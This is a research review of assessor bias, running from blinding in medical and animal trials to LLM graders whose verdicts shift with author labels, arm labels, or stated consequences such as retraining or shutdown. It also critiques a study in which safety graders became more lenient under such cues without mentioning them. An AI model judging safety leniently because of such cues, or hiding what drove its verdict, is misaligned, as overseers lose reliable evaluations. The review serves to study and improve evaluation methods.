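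| Comparison of unblinded with blinded assessors | Evidence | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Moustgaard and colleagues, all subjective outcomes | 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| – outcomes needing little judgement | 155 trials | 0.94 (0.71 to 1.21) |
| – outcomes needing moderate judgement | 165 trials | 1.05 (0.83 to 1.38) |
| – outcomes needing much judgement | 77 trials | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63) |
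| Page and colleagues, mixed outcomes | 4 studies | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| Pitre and colleagues, separate trials | 1,579 trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues, within trials | 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Xu and colleagues, side effects | 858 trials | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

### Evidence from biology and animal research

Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, studied evolutionary biology, where blinding was too rare for the usual comparison of studies, so they searched for blinded experiments and then for a similar unblinded experiment to pair with each. They assembled 93 pairs, of which 83 had usable data, and extracted the effect sizes without knowing which study in a pair was blinded.

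The unblinded study reported the larger effect in 53 of the 83 pairs, and the average gap was 0.55 standard deviations. The median gap was 0.38, so a few extreme results probably raised the average. A meta-analysis, which gives more weight to precise studies, estimated the gap at 0.29 (0.025 to 0.55). That is an exaggeration of about 27%, close to the clinical estimates from paired ratings.

Some of this gap may come from sample size rather than from observers. The blinded studies had an average sample of 66, against 39 for the unblinded ones, though this difference just missed significance. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so those that get published tend to overestimate them. Holman and colleagues also searched thousands of life-science papers by computer. Papers that did not mention blinding had a somewhat higher share of significant results, but their exact p-values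 were no lower on average.

Animal trials of medical treatments show much less bias. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* (Hirst, Howick and colleagues, 2014) combined 28 systematic reviews, most of them about stroke, containing 7,140 comparisons. Effects were only 0.01 standard deviations smaller in blinded studies than in unblinded ones, with an interval from 0.04 smaller to 0.03 larger.

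For neurobehavioural scores, which rate how well an animal moves or behaves, blinded studies reported effects that were 0.06 standard deviations smaller (0.02 to 0.10). Blinding made no significant difference for the volume of brain tissue killed by a stroke, which depends less on the observer's judgement. The contrast between the two outcomes was significant (p = 0.014). But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and a bias of 0.06 standard deviations would rarely change a conclusion.

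### Rosenthal's rats and later experiments

Comparisons of published studies can only suggest that expectations influence results. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal tested this directly in the early 1960s, in some of the first such experiments. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) describes one in which students trained rats to press a lever. Rosenthal's team told some students that their rats were bred to learn such tasks well, and others that theirs were bred to learn them badly. In fact, the team had randomly assigned the students ordinary rats from a single colony.

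The team repeated the experiment with five classes. The supposedly bright rats did better in every class, though the difference was significant only when the team pooled the classes (p = 0.02). In another of Rosenthal's experiments, students recorded better maze performance from rats they believed were good at mazes.

These results do not isolate observer bias, because students who expected more of their rats may have handled or trained them better, in which case the rats really did learn more. *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping* (2025) uses the term "experimenter effects" for this kind of influence on a participant's behaviour. An assessor who only reads a finished record, as an automated grader does, cannot influence behaviour in this way.

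A later experiment that Born describes removed the problem by using video. Researchers asked 157 veterinary students to count friendly and hostile interactions among pigs in two recordings. One was labelled as showing pigs bred to be sociable, and the other as showing ordinary pigs. Both were the same recording, except that one version was mirrored and slightly changed in brightness. The researchers varied which version carried which label and which one students watched first.

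Students counted more friendly interactions and fewer hostile ones when they thought the pigs were sociable. The effect was 0.62 standard deviations, though nobody had offered them a reward for finding it. This study is the closest human equivalent of giving a grader the same transcript under two different labels. It may overstate the bias of professional assessors, since the participants were students and they were more or less told to expect a difference.

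In a similar experiment with hens, the researchers also asked students what they thought of organic and conventional farms. Students with stronger opinions about the hens' quality of life showed more bias. This is more direct evidence that expectations matter than the clinical reviews provide.

### Why the two kinds of comparison disagree

Observer bias can clearly occur, so the lack of any average effect in MetaBLIND is harder to explain. Differences in trial quality cannot have hidden the effect, because badly run trials tend to exaggerate benefits and trials without blinding are more often badly run. In the MetaBLIND data, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of also concealing the allocation sequence, which prevents recruiters from steering particular patients into one group. Confounding of this kind would make unblinded assessment seem to exaggerate benefits more than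 it does, but the ratio was near 1.

Some other feature of the unblinded trials would have to reduce their measured benefits. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that this may happen in trials run under everyday conditions, which are less likely to use blinding and whose patients may follow the treatment less strictly. This explanation is plausible but untested. The ratio stayed between 1.02 and 1.04 after separate adjustments for trial size, missing data, patient blinding and allocation concealment.

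The different kinds of blinding are also hard to separate. In MetaBLIND, the odds that a trial reported blinded assessors were 75 times higher if it reported blinded patients. Wang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, reviewed 80 meta-epidemiological studies and found that results were more consistent when researchers treated the blinding of all parties as one feature. They recommend analysing it that way, but such an analysis would not show how much of the bias comes from assessors.

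Poor reporting is a stronger candidate. If a trial labelled "blinded" had unblinded assessors, or the reverse, the two groups become more alike and the ratio moves toward 1. MetaBLIND often had to infer who was blinded. It assumed, for example, that a placebo-controlled drug trial described as double-blind had blinded its assessors. It had planned to repeat the analysis using only trials whose status was certain, but there were too few.

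This explanation would require many trials to be mislabelled. If a share m of the trials in each group is mislabelled, the measured bias on the logarithmic scale is 1 − 2m times the true bias. With a true ratio of 0.71, mislabelling 10% of the trials in each group would give a measured ratio of about 0.76. A measured ratio of 0.86, the lower end of MetaBLIND's interval, would require 28% of the trials in each group to be mislabelled, and a ratio of 1 would require half. Assessors who guess the treatment have the same effect as mislabelling, so the combined effect could be considerable, but misreporting is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

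Mixing objective and subjective outcomes could explain Page and colleagues' result, since expectations don't affect whether a patient has died, but it cannot explain MetaBLIND's result, which covers only subjective outcomes. MetaBLIND's definition of "subjective" was broad, and 15 of the 46 meta-analyses concerned outcomes such as heart rate, which leave little room for judgement. But the ratio was no lower for the outcomes that needed the most judgement, such as ratings of depression.

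Finally, biases in opposite directions could cancel out. Some assessors may favour the new treatment and others the old one, as seems to have happened in the trials of oral and intravenous drugs for retinitis. The MetaBLIND data cannot rule this out. The best estimate is that the average bias varies little from one medical question to another, and that about 95% of meta-analyses have a ratio between 0.85 and 1.2. But at the upper limit of the estimated variation, the range would be 0.55 to 1.85.

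The animal studies contain some evidence of biases in opposite directions. In a review of erythropoietin for stroke, blinded studies reported effects on behaviour that were 0.33 standard deviations smaller than those in unblinded studies. In a review of bone cancer pain, blinded studies reported effects on tissue and chemical measures that were 0.21 standard deviations larger. Both intervals exclude zero. When Hirst and colleagues ignored the direction of the differences, the average gap rose from 0.01 to 0.08, but they acknowledge that random variation alone produces a gap when direction is ignored.

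Cancelling cannot be the whole explanation either, because opposite biases would also cancel in the paired ratings, which still showed an average bias toward the new treatment. For cancelling to explain the results, the trials with paired ratings would also have to come disproportionately from settings where assessors favour the new treatment. This is possible, as researchers may arrange a second assessor because they fear such bias. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that unblinded assessment causes considerable bias in some settings but say that nobody knows what those settings have in common.

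Results can differ even within one field. Funada and colleagues cite a study of 33 phase 2 cancer trials in which local investigators overestimated tumour response by 17.5%, and two other studies that found no evidence of overestimation.

### The size of the bias and the role of judgement

The paired ratings are better evidence that knowing the treatment changes an assessor's rating, because they compare ratings of the same patients. The comparisons of separate trials cover a wider range of medicine, so they may give a better idea of how much this matters in an ordinary trial. Together, the two kinds of evidence make an average exaggeration of the odds ratio between zero and 20% seem more plausible than the often-quoted 36%. Particular trials could still have much larger biases.

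The evidence that bias grows with the amount of judgement involved is weaker than the idea's intuitive appeal suggests. The best support comes from studies of double blinding. The BRANDO project, which pooled data from seven earlier studies, found a ratio of 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes and 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) for deaths. Wang and colleagues found significant exaggeration in four of five analyses of subjective yes-or-no outcomes, compared with two of eight for objective ones. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* (2022) also reports that unblinded assessors may exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes.

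However, a lack of double blinding affects patients and their carers as well as assessors, so these results may reflect what patients reported or how doctors treated them. MetaBLIND did not reproduce the pattern. Its ratio for trials without double blinding was 1.11 (0.86 to 1.44) when observers reported subjective outcomes.

This kind of bias can occur only when an outcome requires some judgement, but nobody has shown that it increases steadily from slightly subjective outcomes to highly subjective ones. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of unblinded assessment disappeared in trials where several observers had to agree on a rating, which suggests that how people reach a judgement may also matter. This finding might not apply to a panel of automated graders that all see the same label, particularly if they are copies of one model.

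Deciding whether a transcript shows deception is a subjective judgment, more like rating depression than measuring heart rate. MetaBLIND included only eight meta-analyses of highly subjective outcomes, and the interval for their average ratio runs from 0.75 to 1.63, so an exaggeration of 25% remains possible.

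## Graders told who produced the output

Since 2025, several teams have given automated graders the same text under different author labels. The labels often changed the verdicts, but the size of the change varied widely between studies, and in one study it did not correspond to what the label meant.

### "Your own selection" or "another language model"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most tightly controlled of these tests in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They tested whether graders favour their own output, and whether a label alone can make them do so. Ordinary prose makes this hard to settle, because a grader might recognise its own style or its output might really be better, so the models wrote no prose. Instead, each of ten models chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles,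 and did this 30 times. The same ten models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

In the first round, the selections carried no labels. Seven of the ten graders scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point. But nearly every grader rated Kimi's selections highly, so quality probably explains most of that gap. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the graders, and excluded two graders that gave almost everything the same scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

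In the second round, the researchers added labels. For each grader, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the grader and one by another model, that the grader had scored almost equally without labels. The grader then scored each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the real source.

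| Average score | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the grader's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

To estimate the two effects together, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each grader has its own severity and each selection its own quality:

score = β₀ + β_L·label + β_A·source + β_LA·(label × source) + grader + selection

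The label effect, β_L, was 0.43 points (p < 0.001). The source effect, β_A, was 0.02 (p = 0.69), which mainly confirms that the pairs were well matched. True labels had no detectably greater influence than false ones (interaction β_LA = −0.01, p = 0.82). Labels shifted scores for all four qualities, from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how much the story elements depended on one another. The 0.57-point shift is about a third of the standard deviation of those scores.

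Every grader gave higher scores under the "own" label, but the changes from the unlabelled scores varied by grader. Asterisks mark changes that differ significantly from zero.

| Grader | Change with "own" label | Change with "another model" label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13* | −0.52* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30* | −0.34* |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18* | −0.44* |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15* | −0.39* |
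| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08* | −0.27* |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13* | −0.20* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44* | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28* | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19* | −0.38* |

Averaged over the ten graders, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "another model" label lowered them by 0.28. The size of each effect is less certain than the gap between the two labels, because the unlabelled scores come from an earlier round and the researchers had used them to choose the pairs.

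Scoring lists of story elements is an unusual task, so Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, which the ten models had written and a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, which is less than half the earlier effect on a longer scale. It lowered feasibility by 0.12, so a label can shift scores on different parts of a rubric in opposite directions. This may be because graders associate ambitious ideas with impractical ones.

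### Labels that name a model

A brand name carries a reputation that the phrase "another language model" does not. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post on ten titles. All three models then graded the 30 posts, choosing the best post for each title and rating every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models graded the posts without names, with the correct names, and with two sets of false names made by rotating the labels among the models.

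The table gives the share of votes that each grader cast for its own posts.

| Grader | No names | Correct names | Own posts under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% (as "Gemini") |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% (as "Claude") |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 18% (as "Gemini") |

Self-preference cannot explain this pattern, because Gemini mostly rejected its own posts when they carried its name. The name "Claude" helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it, regardless of who wrote it. The graders may have learned these reputations from their training data, though the experiment does not test that.

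Saraf and colleagues report that votes swung by up to 50 percentage points, but they don't specify which comparison produced the largest swing. Ratings moved by at most 12 points out of 100, or 1.2 on the original scale. Votes can magnify a small change in perceived quality, because a post needs to seem only slightly better than its rivals to win. The three posts also competed for the same votes and all changed names at once, so we can't attribute a swing to one label alone. The study is good evidence that names can matter, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect, because it used only ten titles and reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of repetitions.

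*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a larger study, found that names made little difference. Eight graders ranked the same models' answers to 200 medical questions, first with the names hidden and then with them shown. Self-preference was 1.24 places with names hidden, and showing the names reduced it by 0.09 places (0.04 to 0.15), or about 8%. Opposite reactions like those of Claude and Gemini to their own names would cancel out in this pooled figure, so it could hide larger changes. But most of the bias clearly did not depend on seeing names, and the researchers suspect that graders respond to style, formatting or habits of reasoning.

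Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, likewise found that graders from four open-weight model families favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across 9,312 comparisons, after correcting for answer quality. The correction matters because the usual measure of family preference correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. When Chae and colleagues removed prose from the task, they found almost no self-preference without labels, which fits the idea that graders react to familiar writing. Hiding names therefore addresses bias from labels but leaves any preference for familiar writing in place.

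Some apparent label effects may also be ordinary grader inconsistency. *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) compared a scoring gap linked to stated identity with the variation that appeared when the same grader repeated its work. The grader scored information that five AI systems had extracted from documents. The gap clearly exceeded the repeat variation for three systems and could not be distinguished from it for the other two.

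### Five labelling conditions for the same texts

If a grader's verdicts shift when a true label is added, the cause could be the label's content or only the presence of extra words. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses five conditions that can distinguish these explanations. The grader compares two summaries of a document and picks one or declares a tie.

- Blind: neither summary has a label.
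- Truth: the labels give the correct sources, a language model for summary 1 and a traditional sentence-extracting program for summary 2.
- Flip: the two labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no useful information.
- Reveal-After: the grader decides under the flipped labels, then sees the correct ones and may revise.

Since the texts stay fixed, any change from Blind to Truth is caused by the labels. Flip tests whether the grader is following the labels' meaning, because a grader that favours language models should reverse its preference when the labels are swapped. A change under Placebo would mean that even an irrelevant label can alter the verdict. Reveal-After measures whether new information about the source overturns a decision already made. The same conditions could be used to check safety graders routinely.

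The dataset contained 1,000 summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so "Truth" and "Flip" were just two opposite ways to assign the labels. Two people each compared the summaries for 100 documents. One judged 94 pairs to be ties and the other 92. A good grader should therefore nearly always have declared a tie. The five graders, all small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, never did so when asked for a direct verdict. The table shows how many times in 1,000 they chose summary 1.

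| Grader | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the graders chose summary 1 in 51% of cases on average. This rose to 92% under Truth, which attributed summary 1 to a language model, and was still 86% under Flip, which gave summary 2 that attribution instead. The labels changed the graders' choices a great deal, but the graders were not acting on what the labels meant. Perhaps any label made them choose summary 1, though the researchers report randomising the order of presentation, which should have prevented a simple preference for the first text.

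The Flip results also need checking, because two sets of figures cannot both describe the same comparisons. These raw counts show the graders moving toward summary 1 by 26 to 49 percentage points compared with Blind, while a separate breakdown in the paper shows them moving toward summary 2 by 21 to 25 points.

Under Reveal-After, the graders changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues interpret this as strong anchoring to labels, but Mistral seems to have responded to being corrected rather than to the labels. In the raw counts, it chose summary 1 every time under Flip, so the 76% of verdicts it later changed must all have moved away from summary 1. Yet it also chose summary 1 every time when it saw the correct labels from the start. The study doesn't test this explanation directly, because none of its five conditions has a grader reconsider without new labels.

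When the two texts were identical, the graders declared a tie about 98% of the time despite the different labels. When one summary came from a language model and the other, usually much worse, came from an extracting program, they chose the language model's at least 97% of the time. The labels' large effects came from pairs where the texts differed but neither was clearly better.

### Making the grader lock its evidence first

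Tapwal and colleagues tried two ways to make the graders less sensitive to labels. In one, they asked the grader to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict. The other, called Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps. First, the grader writes notes on each summary for each criterion, quoting the passages that support them but giving no score or preference. Next, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which can no longer be changed. Finally, the scores are added up to rank the summaries.

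The list of criteria helped only while the labels were hidden. Graders using it declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons under Blind but only 8% to 22% under Truth, where most of the lost ties became votes for summary 1. Graders with locked evidence declared ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons in both conditions, and they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after a reveal.

A method that nearly always returns a tie will appear unaffected by labels on a test where a tie is nearly always right. It might also miss real differences, and the study does not test whether graders with locked evidence can still detect a modest gap in quality. The verdicts that were not ties are more informative. Across the five graders, summary 1 won 51% of these comparisons under Blind and 52% under Truth, which shows no sign of a label effect, though there were only about 550 of them in each condition.

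The labels remained visible while the grader wrote its notes, so a biased grader could still have selected quotations that fit the labels. Removing the label is simpler and more reliable when the grader doesn't need it. Locking the evidence may be most useful for cues that researchers cannot remove, such as a confident tone. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made it more assertive, graders with locked evidence shifted toward it by at most 2 percentage points, while graders giving a direct verdict shifted by 4 to 11 points. These figures have no confidence intervals, and nobody has yet shown that they apply to larger graders.

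### Whether graders mention the label

If a grader wrote "this answer is better because an expert wrote it", a researcher could find the bias by reading its explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders give such reasons. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, chose the better answer in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave a short reason for each choice. After each pair, the researchers added invented details about who wrote the answers, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author."

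They then swapped the details and measured the change in how often the grader chose the first answer. Suppose it chooses the first answer in 60 of 100 pairs when that answer is labeled as a human's and the other as a language model's, and in 44 when the labels are reversed. The shift is 16 percentage points, the same as the shift measured for GPT-4o on creative texts. Because this is a net figure, changes in opposite directions cancel.

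On creative texts, all six graders favoured the answer attributed to a human, by 7 to 45 points. The stated source appeared in no more than 2% of their explanations. Gemma-3-27B shifted the most, and the source appeared in 1.5% of its explanations. On factual questions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B shifted by six or seven points. These shifts are barely larger than those for an author's stated gender, which ranged from −6 to +4 points with no consistent direction and so give a rough idea of the noise.

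Labels for the date of writing and the author's education had larger effects. Claude 3 Haiku favoured creative texts dated 2025 over those dated 1950 by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date. On factual questions, 46% of Gemma's explanations and 57% of Qwen's mentioned the dates, but the two graders' verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The author's ethnicity was mentioned in 46% of Qwen's factual explanations and 25% of Gemma's, but it hardly changed their verdicts.

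Mentions of the label are therefore a poor guide to its influence on the verdict. A one-sentence reason cannot list every influence, and the required format put the choice before the reason, so a grader that left out the label was not necessarily concealing it. Marioriyad and colleagues did not examine graders that reason at length before they answer, which might mention labels more often. An audit that searched the explanations in this study for mentions of the author would have missed most of the bias and flagged some verdicts that the label had not affected. Comparing verdicts with and without the label is a better test.

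### Bias that comes from the rating scale

Some audits measure a grader's bias with a difference-in-differences. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, uses this method to look for self-preference. For each conversation, it subtracts the other graders' average score from the audited grader's score. It then averages these gaps separately for models from the grader's own vendor and models from unrelated vendors, and subtracts the second average from the first. For GPT-5.1, the result was about 0.17 points in English and 0.26 in Chinese, even after excluding its scores for its own conversations.

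This calculation assumes that a generous grader raises every score by the same amount, but that may not be possible on a scale with a top mark. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a grader that usually rates conversations one point higher than its peers do cannot do so when they give a 5.

| Conversations | Peers' score | Score without a limit | Recorded score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own vendor | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
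| Unrelated vendors, first half | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Unrelated vendors, second half | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The average gap is 1 point for the grader's own vendor and 0.5 for the others, so the audit reports a half-point self-preference that doesn't exist. If the grader's own vendor had produced the better conversations, the same generosity would have looked like a bias against that vendor. Economists have found the same problem in other data. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, call difference-in-differences problematic for outcomes with a limited range and recommend models designed for them. Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data*, offer an estimator for ratings of this kind.

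This objection does not apply to the basic result of a label experiment. A grader that ignores labels will give the same text the same scores under either label, wherever the scale ends. A ceiling can hide part of a label's effect but cannot create one. The objection does apply when researchers compare the sizes of two label effects, because that comparison is a difference-in-differences.

The 0.43-point label effect in the study by Chae and colleagues holds up, as does the finding that true and false labels worked equally well, because the matched selections started from nearly equal scores. The differences among graders are less certain. GPT-5.5's scores did not rise under the "own" label, but it had already given its own selections an average of 6.8 out of 7 on one quality, which left little room for an increase. The limits of the scale can't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek did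 not penalise the "another model" label, since their average scores were near the middle.

Saraf and colleagues concluded that labels affected informativeness ratings more than coherence ratings. Coherence ratings were already near 90% in some conditions, so a favourable name could not raise them much further.

The objection also weakens one conclusion of Tapwal and colleagues, that a list of criteria makes graders more susceptible to labels than a direct verdict does. Without labels, graders giving direct verdicts already chose summary 1 about half the time, so their share could rise by only about 50 points. Graders using the list declared so many ties that they started between 10% and 21%, so their share could rise much further. Under Truth, graders giving direct verdicts still chose summary 1 more often (75% to 100% of the time) than graders using the list (66% to 92%). The objection does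 not affect the comparison of labelled with unlabelled verdicts within each method.

Researchers can check how much a scale's limits affect their results. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studied graders that see earlier scores, separately analyzed tasks whose scores were not near the top. The average shift there was still −0.23 points (−0.34 to −0.10), so the ceiling alone did not explain the bias. Researchers can also use a Tobit model, which treats a top score of 5 as "at least 5" and estimates the effect on an unlimited scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to policy risks, refitted its results this way and found that a ceiling had reduced the measured effects in only one of its two experiments. The Tobit estimate depends on assumptions about scores that nobody can observe, so it is best reported alongside the ordinary one.

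### From author labels to arm labels

A label that names an output's author or experimental arm should not change a grader's verdict. The label experiments show that author labels sometimes do, and that graders may not mention the labels. No one seems to have tested how graders react to arm labels such as "baseline" and "fine-tuned on harmful data".

A brand name is probably closer to an arm label than the words "your own selection" are, because it creates an expectation about quality, but an arm label can create a much more specific one. The label "fine-tuned on harmful data" identifies the fault to look for, and it is evidence of how the model tends to behave, though not of what it did in this transcript. Arm labels might therefore have a larger effect than any measured so far. A label such as "candidate for release" would also give the grader a separate cue about what its verdict will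 lead to.

The effect of a label also depends on the task. Most of these experiments had graders compare or rate the quality of texts, and Marioriyad and colleagues found larger shifts for creative writing than for factual answers. In a safety evaluation, a label can influence a grader less when the rubric covers whether a model deleted a file than when it covers whether the model's tone was manipulative.

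A moderate shift in scores could matter when a study counts only the transcripts beyond a cut-off. Suppose 10% of a model's replies score low enough to count as misaligned, and an arm label lowers every reply's score by a third of a standard deviation, roughly the largest shift that Chae and colleagues measured. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 17% would fall below the cut-off. The increase would be much smaller if most harmless replies scored far above the cut-off, as they may when misbehaviour is rare and obvious. But even a small shift can mislead, as Schultzberg's example of the support agent showed.

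## Graders told what their verdict will cause

Some grader prompts state what will happen to the target model if it scores badly. *Context Over Content* (Gupta et al., April 2026), the main experiment on how this cue affects safety verdicts, reports that stated consequences make graders more lenient and that the graders' reasoning shows no trace of the influence. The data give reasonable support for a small shift on borderline answers and much weaker support for the paper's other claims.

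### The experiment

The researchers assembled 1,520 answers and then froze the set, so every grader read the same texts under every condition. The questions came from HarmBench (requests for harmful content), WildGuard (real attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and MT-Bench (ordinary questions that test general quality). The set contains equal numbers of four types of answer:

- Safe answers, which a model wrote under instructions to stay within policy.
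- Borderline answers, which are subtly harmful or misleading. One explains which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the safety advice.
- Refusals.
- Openly harmful answers, copied from existing datasets.

The graders were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ("R1" below), a smaller model that reasons at length before it answers. Each grader labelled every answer SAFE or UNSAFE under each of four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

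The baseline system prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three prompts each added a stated consequence. In one, models with consistently low scores would be retrained. In another, they would be permanently shut down. In the third, models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The paper calls this a single added sentence, but each addition has two sentences and begins with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT".

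The outcome measure is the verdict shift, in percentage points:

verdict shift = (100/N) × Σ (vᵢ with the statement − vᵢ at baseline)

Here N is the number of answers, and vᵢ is 1 if the grader calls answer i UNSAFE and 0 if it calls it SAFE. A negative shift means the grader became more lenient. R1 flagged 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench answers (about 49) at baseline and 23.3% (about 35) when its prompt mentioned deployment, a shift of −9.8 points.

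### Results by type of answer

That fall is the paper's headline result, and most of the other shifts are much smaller. The table averages the published shifts over the three statements and the graders. The MT-Bench column leaves out R1, which has at most 13 verdicts there for any type of answer.

| Type of answer | HarmBench | WildGuard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −2.0 | +0.2 | −2.3 |
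| Borderline | −5.9 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
| Refusal | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| Openly harmful | −2.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |

Verdicts on borderline answers shifted the most, as one would expect if a cue mainly affects close calls. On HarmBench, all three graders judged these answers more leniently under all three statements. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 was consistently more lenient, by 2.7 to 4.0 points, while Qwen's verdicts stayed the same or became up to 2 points stricter.

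Strictness increased most on MT-Bench refusals, where DeepSeek-V3 flagged up to 11.3 points more answers as unsafe. Refusing to answer an ordinary question is unhelpful but hardly unsafe, yet Qwen flagged 77% of these refusals even at baseline. The prompt did not define "unsafe", and the graders evidently applied the word to some answers that were merely bad.

Leniency can also make a grader more accurate. The statements reduced Qwen's false alarms on safe HarmBench answers from 10.0% to 7.3%, but they also reduced its detection of openly harmful ones from 96.0% to between 92.0% and 94.7%. The borderline answers are ambiguous by design and have no human labels, so nobody knows whether R1's 33% or its 23% was more accurate.

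The paper reports nine averages across HarmBench and WildGuard, one for each pairing of a grader with a statement, and they range from −2.2 to −3.5 points. Its detailed results give averages between −0.3 and −2.6. Five of the nine published averages match the figures for HarmBench alone, so the researchers may have left WildGuard out by mistake.

### How much of the pattern is chance

As evidence that the leniency is systematic, Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of the 72 shifts on HarmBench and WildGuard were zero or negative. If each shift were an independent coin toss, that would happen less than once in 1,000 times. The detailed results contain 56 such shifts, 46 negative and 10 zero. The zeros are not evidence of leniency, and six of them are Qwen's verdicts on refusals, which it never flagged on these benchmarks under any prompt.

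Without the zeros, the count is 46 to 16, which would still be very unlikely by chance if the shifts were independent. But all three statements are compared with the same baseline run, so if a grader happened to flag unusually many answers in that run, all three shifts would look lenient.

Averaging over the statements removes this problem and leaves 24 comparisons, one for each grader, benchmark and type of answer. Graders were more lenient in 17, stricter in five and unchanged in two (one-sided p = 0.008). This p-value still overstates the evidence, because the three graders read the same answers. Almost all of the imbalance comes from HarmBench, where graders were more lenient in 11 comparisons and stricter in none, compared with six and five on WildGuard.

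The researchers also tested individual shifts with McNemar's test, which uses only the answers whose verdict changed. It checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would allow. They describe all five tests they report as significant. The paper does not give the number of changes in each direction, but the net change limits how small a p-value can be.

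| Shift tested | Net fall in flagged answers | Two-sided p if none moved the other way | Two-sided p if five did |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, HarmBench, deployment | about 14 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |
| R1, HarmBench, retraining | about 10 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MT-Bench, deployment | 10 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Qwen, HarmBench, retraining | 9 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench, deployment | 11 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

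The paper reports p < 0.001 for DeepSeek-V3 on MT-Bench, which is impossible in a two-sided test. For R1 under the retraining statement, it reports p < 0.01, which requires that at most one or two verdicts moved the other way. That is hard to believe, because the researchers ran R1 at a temperature of 0.6, which adds randomness and can produce different verdicts from the same prompt. They ran the other two graders at zero.

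The five tests were also not a fair sample. The researchers describe them as the five largest shifts, but DeepSeek-V3's increases of 8.8 and 11.3 points on MT-Bench refusals were larger than three of them. A strict (Bonferroni) correction for all 102 published shifts would require a p-value below about 0.0005. Four of the five could not reach that threshold, and the headline result could do so only if no verdict moved the other way.

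Without the correction, about 16 verdicts would have had to move the other way for the headline result to lose significance, so it is probably not pure noise. Its size is probably exaggerated, though, because it is the largest of the 72 shifts on the two safety benchmarks. The average shift of −5.9 points for borderline HarmBench answers is a better guide to the size of the effect.

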